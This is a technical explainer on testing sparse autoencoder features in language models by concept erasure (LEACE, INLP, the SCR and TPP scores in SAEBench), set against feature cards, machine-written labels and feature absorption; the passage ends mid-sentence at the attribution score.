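# Testing sparse autoencoder features by concept erasure instead of by feature cards

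## Sparse autoencoders, probes and what it means to erase a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity to make that activity easier to read. It takes the list of numbers the model computes at some point in its processing and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. People usually decide what a latent means by looking at its feature card, which shows the texts that activate it most. Concept erasure is a more demanding test. If certain latents carry the concept of gender, for example, switching them off should remove gender from the model's activity and leave the rest unchanged.

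### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a very small model popular in interpretability experiments, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. Those numbers must encode whatever the model has computed about the token so far, such as that it is a verb or that the text is French.

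Each number, or neuron, usually stands for more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training tiny networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it kept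 all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have far more room than this example suggests.

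Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also found it hard to define a feature. They tried three definitions and worked with the last, which is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Nobody can look up which properties meet this definition for a real language model, so anyone who evaluates an SAE has no list of true features to compare it with.

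### How an SAE encodes and decodes

If superposition is right, neurons are the wrong axes to look along, and the thing to find is the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models to do that. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper behind the main public suite of SAE evaluations, write the basic design in three lines, where x is the activation vector:

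h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_E is a template for one latent. Multiplying it with x entry by entry, summing the products and adding the bias gives the latent's response, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_D is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by its latent's value in h, plus a constant. Training uses no labels. It lowers the loss in the third line, which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the latent values. The second term pushes the SAE to use few latents. Training also holds the columns of W_D at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the values in h and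 lengthening the directions to match.

Researchers want a small L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. The loss uses a sum of the latents' values because a count provides no useful gradient for training. The SAEs trained for SAEBench have up to about 65,000 latents, and earlier work had found the most interpretable latents in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. The activation has only two numbers, x = (5, 4), and the SAE has three latents and no biases. Latent A fires on biographies of women and has the direction (1, 0). Latent B fires on biographies of nurses and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Latent C fires on something else and has the direction (0, −1). The encoder's templates are (1, −0.75) for A, (0, 1.25) for B and (0, −1) for C. Their dot products with x are 5 − 3 = 2 for A, 5 for B and −4 for C. ReLU turns the −4 into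 0, so only A and B are active on this token. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which gives back (5, 4) exactly.

Zero-ablation means setting a chosen latent to zero and decoding again. Zeroing latent A changes the activation to (3, 4), which removes everything A added and leaves B's contribution unchanged. It is less clear whether this removes gender, because the nurse direction also points partly along (1, 0).

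Several designs vary this recipe, mostly to get a better reconstruction at the same L0:

- ReLU SAEs are the original design, as above.
- TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latent values on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance.
- BatchTopK SAEs make the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at k.
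- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold and let a value through only when it clears the threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs change the loss: nested portions of the dictionary, small inside large, each have to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside them.

### Why low error and low L0 prove little

Reconstruction error and L0 are easy to compute, and for years they were the main evidence that a new SAE design was an improvement, but neither measures whether the latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate latent for each one. Both metrics would be ideal, but the dictionary would explain nothing because it would only be a lookup table.

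Real SAEs fail in a less extreme way, called feature absorption, that can still score well on the same two numbers. Suppose one latent stands for "mammal" and another for "pig". A token about a pig should activate both. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs. The reconstruction is as good as before and L0 goes down. The mammal latent now represents "mammal, except pigs", and such exceptions can be hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption matters a good deal for erasure, because zeroing the "mammal" latent doesn't remove the mammal concept from tokens about pigs.

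The loss-recovered score is a more practical measure of fidelity. It measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The score is 1 if the replacement doesn't worsen the predictions and 0 if it worsens them as much as deleting the activation would. This at least measures behaviour, but it evaluates all the latents together, so the score can be high even when the individual latents are meaningless.

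Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, treats SAE quality as how closely the learned directions match meaningful features. Nobody can measure this on real models, but on artificial activations with a known dictionary, one score measures whether a latent's direction matches a true feature and another measures whether the latent fires when that feature is present. An SAE can do well on one and badly on the other, so even if the texts that most activate a latent look sensible, the latent may still add the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

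### Linear probes and erasure before SAEs

Testing whether a concept has been erased requires a way to detect it. The standard detector is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples. It takes the dot product of the activation and a learned weight vector w, adds a bias, and counts the concept as present when the result is positive. If the probe does much better than always guessing the most common label, the concept is linearly readable from the activations.

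Whether a concept appears erased can depend on the choice of probe. In the example above, suppose every woman in the data is a nurse with the activation (5, 4), and every man is a non-nurse with the activation (0, 0). A probe that uses only the first number, with a cut-off at 2, separates them perfectly. So does a probe with weights (1, −0.75) and a cut-off at 1. Zeroing latent A lowers the first probe's output for the women from 5 to 3, so it still classifies them as women. The same ablation lowers the second probe's output from 2 to 0, so the concept looks erased.

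Work on erasing concepts began with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten pairs of words such as she–he and mother–father, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences. They treated this as the gender direction and subtracted it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". They then made each neutral word equally distant from both members of a gendered pair. They noted that this equalising step has a drawback. People "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and the step removes that distinction.

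In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods and could still recover much of the gender information from the distances between the supposedly neutral words, so removing one hand-picked direction was not enough to erase gender.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns from the data which directions to remove. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe for the concept, then remove the direction it uses from the activations. They repeat this with new probes until none does better than guessing. On word embeddings, removing ten directions found this way reduced the accuracy of linear gender classification from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. Removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time after INLP,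 which is designed to defeat only linear probes.

INLP also removes more than it needs to. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-aimed projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then showed that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output on the class average, and with the usual convex losses, the spread around that average cannot lower the expected loss.

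LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit that makes the averages coincide:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. To erase part of speech from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the concept partly readable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main erasure method, but points out that some linear scores can still rank examples better than chance when the averages are equal.

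### The two demands

All of these methods must remove the concept while preserving the rest of the information in the activation. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since deleting the whole activation removes the concept and leaving it unchanged preserves the rest.

Neglecting the second demand also distorts conclusions about the first. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and measured how well it then predicted text. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, an older and less precise method. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Anyone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

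LEACE uses concept labels to compute its edit, whereas an SAE's directions are fixed before anyone names the concept, and the tester can only choose which latents to zero. A clean erasure is therefore some evidence that the dictionary had already separated that concept from others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) say explicitly that they want to measure SAEs, not improve on the best erasers. Zeroing suits this purpose better than turning latents up or swapping their values. Large changes to a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more, whereas zeroing removes a concept completely only if the tester has found all the latents that carry it.

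### Firing with a concept and mattering to it

A latent may fire whenever a concept is present without affecting what the model does with that concept. Similarly, a probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They used linear probes to read various grammatical properties from BERT, then removed each property with INLP and checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

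| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, nothing removed | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily read phrase starts, but removing them did no harm, except that accuracy fell by less than a point when the word to predict was hidden from BERT, as in its training. Part of speech clearly mattered. Elazar and colleagues conclude the same about grammatical dependency, but the evidence for this is weak, because INLP removed so many directions (738) that the control was nearly as destructive as the erasure. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of removal.

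The texts that activate an SAE latent can be a poor guide to what removing it would erase. For example, "apostrophe" is a fair description of what activates one latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied, but removing that latent mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in possessives and "let's". Two other latents fired on the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't", so anyone who wanted to erase apostrophes would have to find those too.

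That experiment measured the language model's own predictions. Most erasure scores for SAEs measure a probe's performance instead, because this requires only the SAE and saved activations, without running the model again. If the probe fails after an ablation, one linear classifier has lost its signal. The language model may never have relied on that signal, in which case the ablation would not change its output.

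## What a feature card shows and what it leaves out

The public website Neuronpedia hosts feature cards, also called feature dashboards, for many popular SAEs. Papers often print a few cards as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful units. Nearly everything on a card describes when the latent fires, not what it adds to the activation.

### A card, item by item

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, print short cards for latents that they drew at random. One is latent 93790, from an SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B. It has four items:

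- **Top-activating texts.** The three strongest mention the Economic Development Transportation Fund, the Williamsburg Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation.
- **Active tokens.** The latent fires on "Development" in all three texts and also on "Authority" in one. It doesn't fire on "Economic".
- **Activation values.** These are about 21.4, 20.3 and 20.0. They have no common scale across latents.
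- **Label.** It begins "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business" and adds that these often refer to growth, progress and improvement.

Cards on Neuronpedia also list the output tokens that the latent promotes. To find them, the software multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, then selects the tokens with the highest scores. This list is the only item on the card about the latent's effects, and it is rough because the calculation leaves out any processing of the direction by later layers.

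A person can write the label by looking for what the activating texts share. SAEs have too many latents to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels from a set of these texts. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labeling 540 latents cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost another $45.

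The label on latent 93790 goes well beyond the three texts on its card, which would equally support "the word 'Development' in the name of a public body or fund". The labelling model may have had more examples, but a reader of the card can't tell whether the latent fires on "business" or "economic growth".

### Strong activations, weak ones and the choice of texts

Top texts are a tiny and unusual sample of a latent's activations. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the average latent fires on about 0.37% of tokens, or 3,700 times per million tokens. Ten top texts show about 0.3% of those activations. The weaker activations may follow the same pattern, a looser version of it or something unrelated. Zero-ablation removes strong and weak activations alike, so a tester who picks latents by their top texts also removes many activations that nobody has examined.

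The pattern in the top texts can also depend on where the texts came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and listed the sentences that most activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters took documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron with confidence.

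Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how common this was. They knew which collection each set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
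| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. A bigger problem for anyone who relies on cards is that the top sentences for randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to stand for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentence furthest along any direction tends to have neighbours that are nearly as far along it and share its subject. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the neighbourhood at the far end of a direction changes with the collection, and so does the direction's apparent meaning. Some of the illusion comes from the annotators. One found an average of 0.56 patterns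 per set, and another found 1.6.

They also looked beyond the top ten sentences by sorting each collection by a neuron's activation, cutting it into fifths and checking whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. So some neurons do track a concept in every collection, but the top sentences are a poor way to identify it, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten may share a different one.

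This experiment used neurons and whole-sentence vectors, so the percentages may not apply to latents. But people read feature cards the same way, and a card built from one corpus has the same weakness.

Authors also choose which cards to print. An SAE with 65,000 latents could easily contain a few dozen striking ones even if most were hard to interpret. The random sample from Heap and colleagues avoids this selection, though it includes only three latents from the trained model. One fires on "Security" in texts about cyber security, although its label also mentions "oz", as in ounces, which appears in none of the three texts. Another is the "Development" latent. The third is labelled as punctuation and grammatical elements, but its top texts show it firing on "in JDK", on an unreadable symbol and on a piece of code for a file path. Probably only the security latent would have been chosen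 as a showcase example. In work on image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that evaluation still consists mostly of examples and structural measures like reconstruction error.

### How accurate the labels are

A label can cover inputs that don't activate the unit and miss inputs that do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both errors in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took their labels from Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Bills and colleagues had scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues tested the method at its best by sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

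For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these, which is the labels' precision. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated each neuron. GPT-3.5 classified 50% of these tokens as covered by the labels, which is their recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels carry information.

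A reader could hardly have guessed the errors. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labelled for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

GPT-4's own scores did not reflect this, as their correlation with F1 across the 300 labels was −0.1. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the test set, which contained only five top-activating texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the score will drop only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one text in 10,000, the chance of that is about 0.05%.

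Some labels are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of the labels in the full set contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is a broad category followed by "specifically", as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a neuron with that label should fire on a question mark, and someone has to decide this before counting errors. Someone testing by erasure has to make the same kind of decision when choosing labelled examples to represent a concept.

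Both the units and the labelling models have changed since 2023, so 0.56 is not an estimate for SAE latents today. The problem with the test set doesn't depend on the units or the labelling model.

### When another latent has absorbed the missing cases

SAE latents have their own source of error, called feature absorption, in which a "mammal" latent, for example, stops activating on pigs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and found it in real SAEs. They used first letters as the concept because whether a word starts with S is beyond dispute, and they worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

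In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", even though a linear probe can recover the first letter from the activation there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues next showed that latent 1085 supplies the missing letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When they zeroed latents one at a time, latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. They then subtracted the probe's direction from latent 1085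 and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared.

They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let f₁ be the direction for the general feature and f₂ the direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and suppose that f₂ never appears without f₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

general latent: encoder template f₁ − δf₂, decoder direction f₁

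specific latent: encoder template f₂, decoder direction f₂ + δf₁

If only the general feature is present, the general latent takes the value 1 and the reconstruction is f₁, which is correct. If both are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂, the general latent takes the value 1 − δ and the specific latent takes the value 1. The decoder then gives (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is correct whatever δ is. The two latent values add up to 2 − δ, so the average penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

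P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(general only)

and it falls as δ rises. In their main simulation, the general feature appears in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%. With those frequencies, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. If training fixes the length at 1, that latent has to fire at √2 instead, and the penalty is about 0.27, which is still a saving. The SAE they trained on simulated data behaved accordingly. It recovered all four features when they occurred independently and showed absorption once one feature appeared only alongside another.

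In a variant where the general feature had varying strength, its latent didn't always turn off when the specific feature was also present. It fired at 0.22 in that case, compared with 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone. A list of top texts will not show activations that weak.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because their measure counts only cases in which the main latents for a letter are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It misses cases in which several latents represent the letter together.

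Removing "starts with S" from "short" would mean zeroing latent 1085. A tester who chose latents by their cards would skip it because it looks like a latent for a single word. Zeroing it would probably also remove part of the model's representation of that word's meaning.

### Automated interpretability scores

Some SAEs have millions of latents, far too many for people to check by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline in which language models both write the labels and test them. Karvonen and colleagues use a version of it in SAEBench:

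1. A language model reads a range of texts that activate the latent and writes a label.
2. The software assembles a test set from texts that activate the latent at different strengths and random texts as controls.
3. The language model sees the label and the test texts and predicts which of them activate the latent. The share it gets right is the latent's automated interpretability score.

The prediction task comes in several forms. In detection, the judge decides whether any token in a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, the judge predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes much more compute than the other two.

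Automated scoring of feature labels improves on printed cards. The software can draw latents at random, so authors cannot choose the flattering ones. The test set includes weak activations, and a label that sounds good but predicts activations badly gets a low score.

Random controls still leave the gap that Huang and colleagues described, because random texts seldom contain near misses. The label "starts with S" on latent 6510 would lose points only if a test text contained "short" or another absorbed word. Even then, it might lose none under detection, because most passages contain some other word starting with S on which the latent does fire. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues report that as they enlarged their SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability scores generally rose while absorption got worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design.

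Most of these scores also depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If a researcher shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, every detection and fuzzing score would stay the same, but the effects of erasure would change because ablating a latent removes its decoder direction. Paulo and colleagues include one exception, intervention scoring, which assesses how interpretable the effects of changing a latent are. They found that it explains some latents that the other scores miss.

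### Readable latents in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran a more stringent test of the automated scores by training SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model). As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed in new random noise for each token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, labelled them and scored the labels, mostly by fuzzing.

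The control scored near chance. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. Their cards show why:

| Network | Latent fires on | Subjects of the top texts | Label, in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | "trainers" | a tennis club, medical simulators, sports shoes | "Nouns denoting people who train others" |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | "tasks" | online captchas, the work of mitochondria | "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished" |
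| Random weights throughout | "Stark" | a university orchestra in Starkville, a lighting firm, Tony Stark | individuals or entities "having authority over something" |

Each of these latents detects a single token. The labelling model then describes a meaning for the token, which sometimes fits the texts and sometimes, as with "Stark", is unrelated to them. A latent can detect tokens in a random network because the network still gives each token a consistent vector. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives an equally sparse combination of new directions, which an SAE can also find.

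Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens a latent responds to. Only in the trained model did latents respond to a wider spread of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones. The trained model was also the only one with latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which is roughly what one would hope for from a latent that stands for an abstract concept.

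The result is weaker for the smallest models, where random networks scored lower than trained ones. Earlier work on a one-layer transformer also found that automated scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Some labels from random networks correctly describe what activates the latent, but a readable latent isn't enough to conclude that the model has learned a concept.

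Poor SAEs can also get good automated interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than their standard SAEs but scored similarly. Klotz and colleagues compared metrics for telling trained SAEs from untrained ones on image models and found that only their own two metrics did so reliably.

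### What cards are good for

Cards are still useful as long as people treat what they suggest as hypotheses rather than findings. An erasure test needs a concept that someone has already thought of, and cards are one of the few ways to find a concept that nobody had in mind. Despite their bad results, Huang and colleagues accept that machine-written labels can help people explore hypotheses about what a model computes.

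Cards also cover far more latents than tests that need labelled data, because a card can be made for any latent that fires. An erasure test for gender requires texts labelled by gender, and no comparable dataset exists for most of what a language model represents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised scores cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

They also concede that numbers may miss what a researcher learns from looking at latents one by one. For example, in their own work on absorption, they found cases by manual inspection that the original absorption measure had missed, so they revised it to count partial absorption and absorption spread over several latents. Similarly, a person who read the "trainers" card would see at once that the latent detects a word, which the fuzzing score did not show.

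### Claims about inputs and claims about effects

Someone who labels a latent "gender" claims that it fires on text that indicates a person's gender and on no other input. Precision and recall test that claim, but a latent that passes may still be responding to something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and test whether the latents matched to that attribute respond in the right direction.

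People often also take the label to mean that the model uses this latent to represent gender, and that changing the latent would change how the model handles gender. Huang and colleagues tested the equivalent claim for neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" while setting the chosen neurons to the values they take when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should answer 2001. The team ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations.

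Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons, except for numbers, where they changed them somewhat more often. Neurons chosen because their measured activations tracked the concept changed the answers far more often than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect. Activations measured directly on relevant inputs therefore helped predict effects, but the labels left out much of that information. Even so, changing the answers took hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

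## Preparing the concept, the data, the probe and the latents

To prepare an erasure test, the tester first chooses a concept, then finds texts with reliable labels for it, trains a probe to detect it and chooses which latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues developed a procedure for this in their 2024 paper on concept erasure, and SAEBench adopted most of it the next year.

The procedure provides the inputs for two scores. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how much of a biased probe's lost accuracy the tester recovers by zeroing the latents behind the bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) zeroes one class's latents and measures how much more accuracy that class's probe loses than the other classes' probes do. SAEBench computes both scores without anyone reading a feature card.

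### Concepts with labels

Karvonen and colleagues use two public datasets. Bias in Bios contains professional biographies, each labeled with the person's occupation and gender. The other contains Amazon reviews from many product categories, each labeled with its category and with a sentiment based on the customer's rating. Each text therefore has two labels that could in principle occur in any combination, which SCR requires.

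These labels define the concept in this test, so "gender" means whatever separates the biographies labelled male from those labelled female. That surely includes pronouns and first names, and it may include subtler differences in how people write about men and women. A latent that only detects "she" can therefore count as a gender latent, just as a more abstract one can.

The language model must also represent the concept well, or a low score could be due to the model rather than the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues left the Amazon data out of their tests on Pythia-70M because probes on that model were poor at identifying the product category.

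### Biased and balanced sets

To prepare the data for SCR, the tester picks two professions, such as professor and nurse, and builds two sets of biographies. The balanced set contains all four combinations of profession and gender. The biased set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly.

Karvonen and colleagues average the SCR score in SAEBench over eight pairs of classes, so that no single pair decides the result:

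| Dataset | Misleading cue | Pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Software / electronics; toys and games / industrial and scientific goods; books / music on CD or vinyl; office products / pet supplies |

TPP needs only one label per text. For each class, the tester contrasts texts from that class with a random mix of texts from the others. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories, but any text dataset with several classes would work. TPP was invented because few datasets have the paired labels that SCR needs.

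### A probe that reads two signals

For SCR, the tester trains a linear probe on the biased set and then evaluates it on the balanced set in two ways, as a classifier of profession and as a classifier of gender. Karvonen and colleagues report these accuracies before any ablation (the means are simple averages of the two columns):

| Model | Professions | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Mean |
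|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | 77% | 72% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | 86% | 63% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | 69% | 80% | 74.5% |

The means are nearly identical because they cannot exceed 75%. The probe has only two possible answers, which amount to "male professor" and "female nurse". Half of the balanced set consists of people who fit one of these descriptions. On that half, the probe gets both labels right or both wrong. The other half consists of female professors and male nurses, and there every answer gets exactly one label right. If c is the probe's accuracy on the first half, then

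gender accuracy + profession accuracy = ½ × 2c + ½ × 1 = c + ½

so the mean is c/2 + ¼, which reaches 75% only when c is 1.

This limit also holds after an ablation, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the probe makes its predictions. Profession accuracy can therefore reach 100% only if gender accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. An ideal removal of gender would produce this result.

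For this to work, the probe must have learned something about both labels. If it scores 95% on profession and 50% on gender, zeroing the profession latents can't raise gender accuracy much, because the probe has no gender signal to use. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose pairs of classes for which the probe reached at least 60% on each label. This requirement is sensible, but it means they selected the test cases partly for how well the metric works on them.

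A probe may classify the biased set almost perfectly using gender, profession or both, so the signal it learns depends on the language model and the details of training. On Pythia-70M, the probes relied mostly on gender, and Karvonen and colleagues zeroed gender latents to improve the classification of profession. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession, so they zeroed profession latents to improve the classification of gender. Their results on Gemma biographies therefore mainly show how well the SAEs isolate profession, although the method is usually described as removing gender bias.

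The probe's bias depended on two training settings, batch size and learning rate. Batch size is the number of texts the probe processes between updates to its weights. With a large batch on Gemma-2-2B, gender accuracy stayed below 55%, while a smaller batch gave a more even mix of the two signals. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and a high rate made both the direction and the strength of the bias vary. Karvonen and colleagues chose a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001, with 4,000 texts each cut to 128 tokens and five passes through the data. SAEBench keeps the batch size and learning rate but makes 20 passes and adds a small penalty on the size of the probe's weights.

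Chanin describes both the batch size and the penalty as "load-bearing" for the SCR score. He tried batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 on artificial activations with a known dictionary. The score tracked the true quality of the SAEs best at 16 and substantially less well at 64. This result supports the default, though it comes from a single random seed. It is also a little worrying, because the probe's batch size has nothing to do with the SAE. The documentation for *SAE Bench*, the software package that runs the suite, recommends using the same evaluation batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because some steps may otherwise give slightly different results.

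### The attribution score

The tester now has a probe and an SAE with thousands of latents, and needs to know which latents the probe depends on. Because both the decoder and the probe are linear, this takes very little computation. If w is the probe's weight vector, dₐ is the decoder direction of latent a and hₐ is its activation, the probe's output on the reconstruction is

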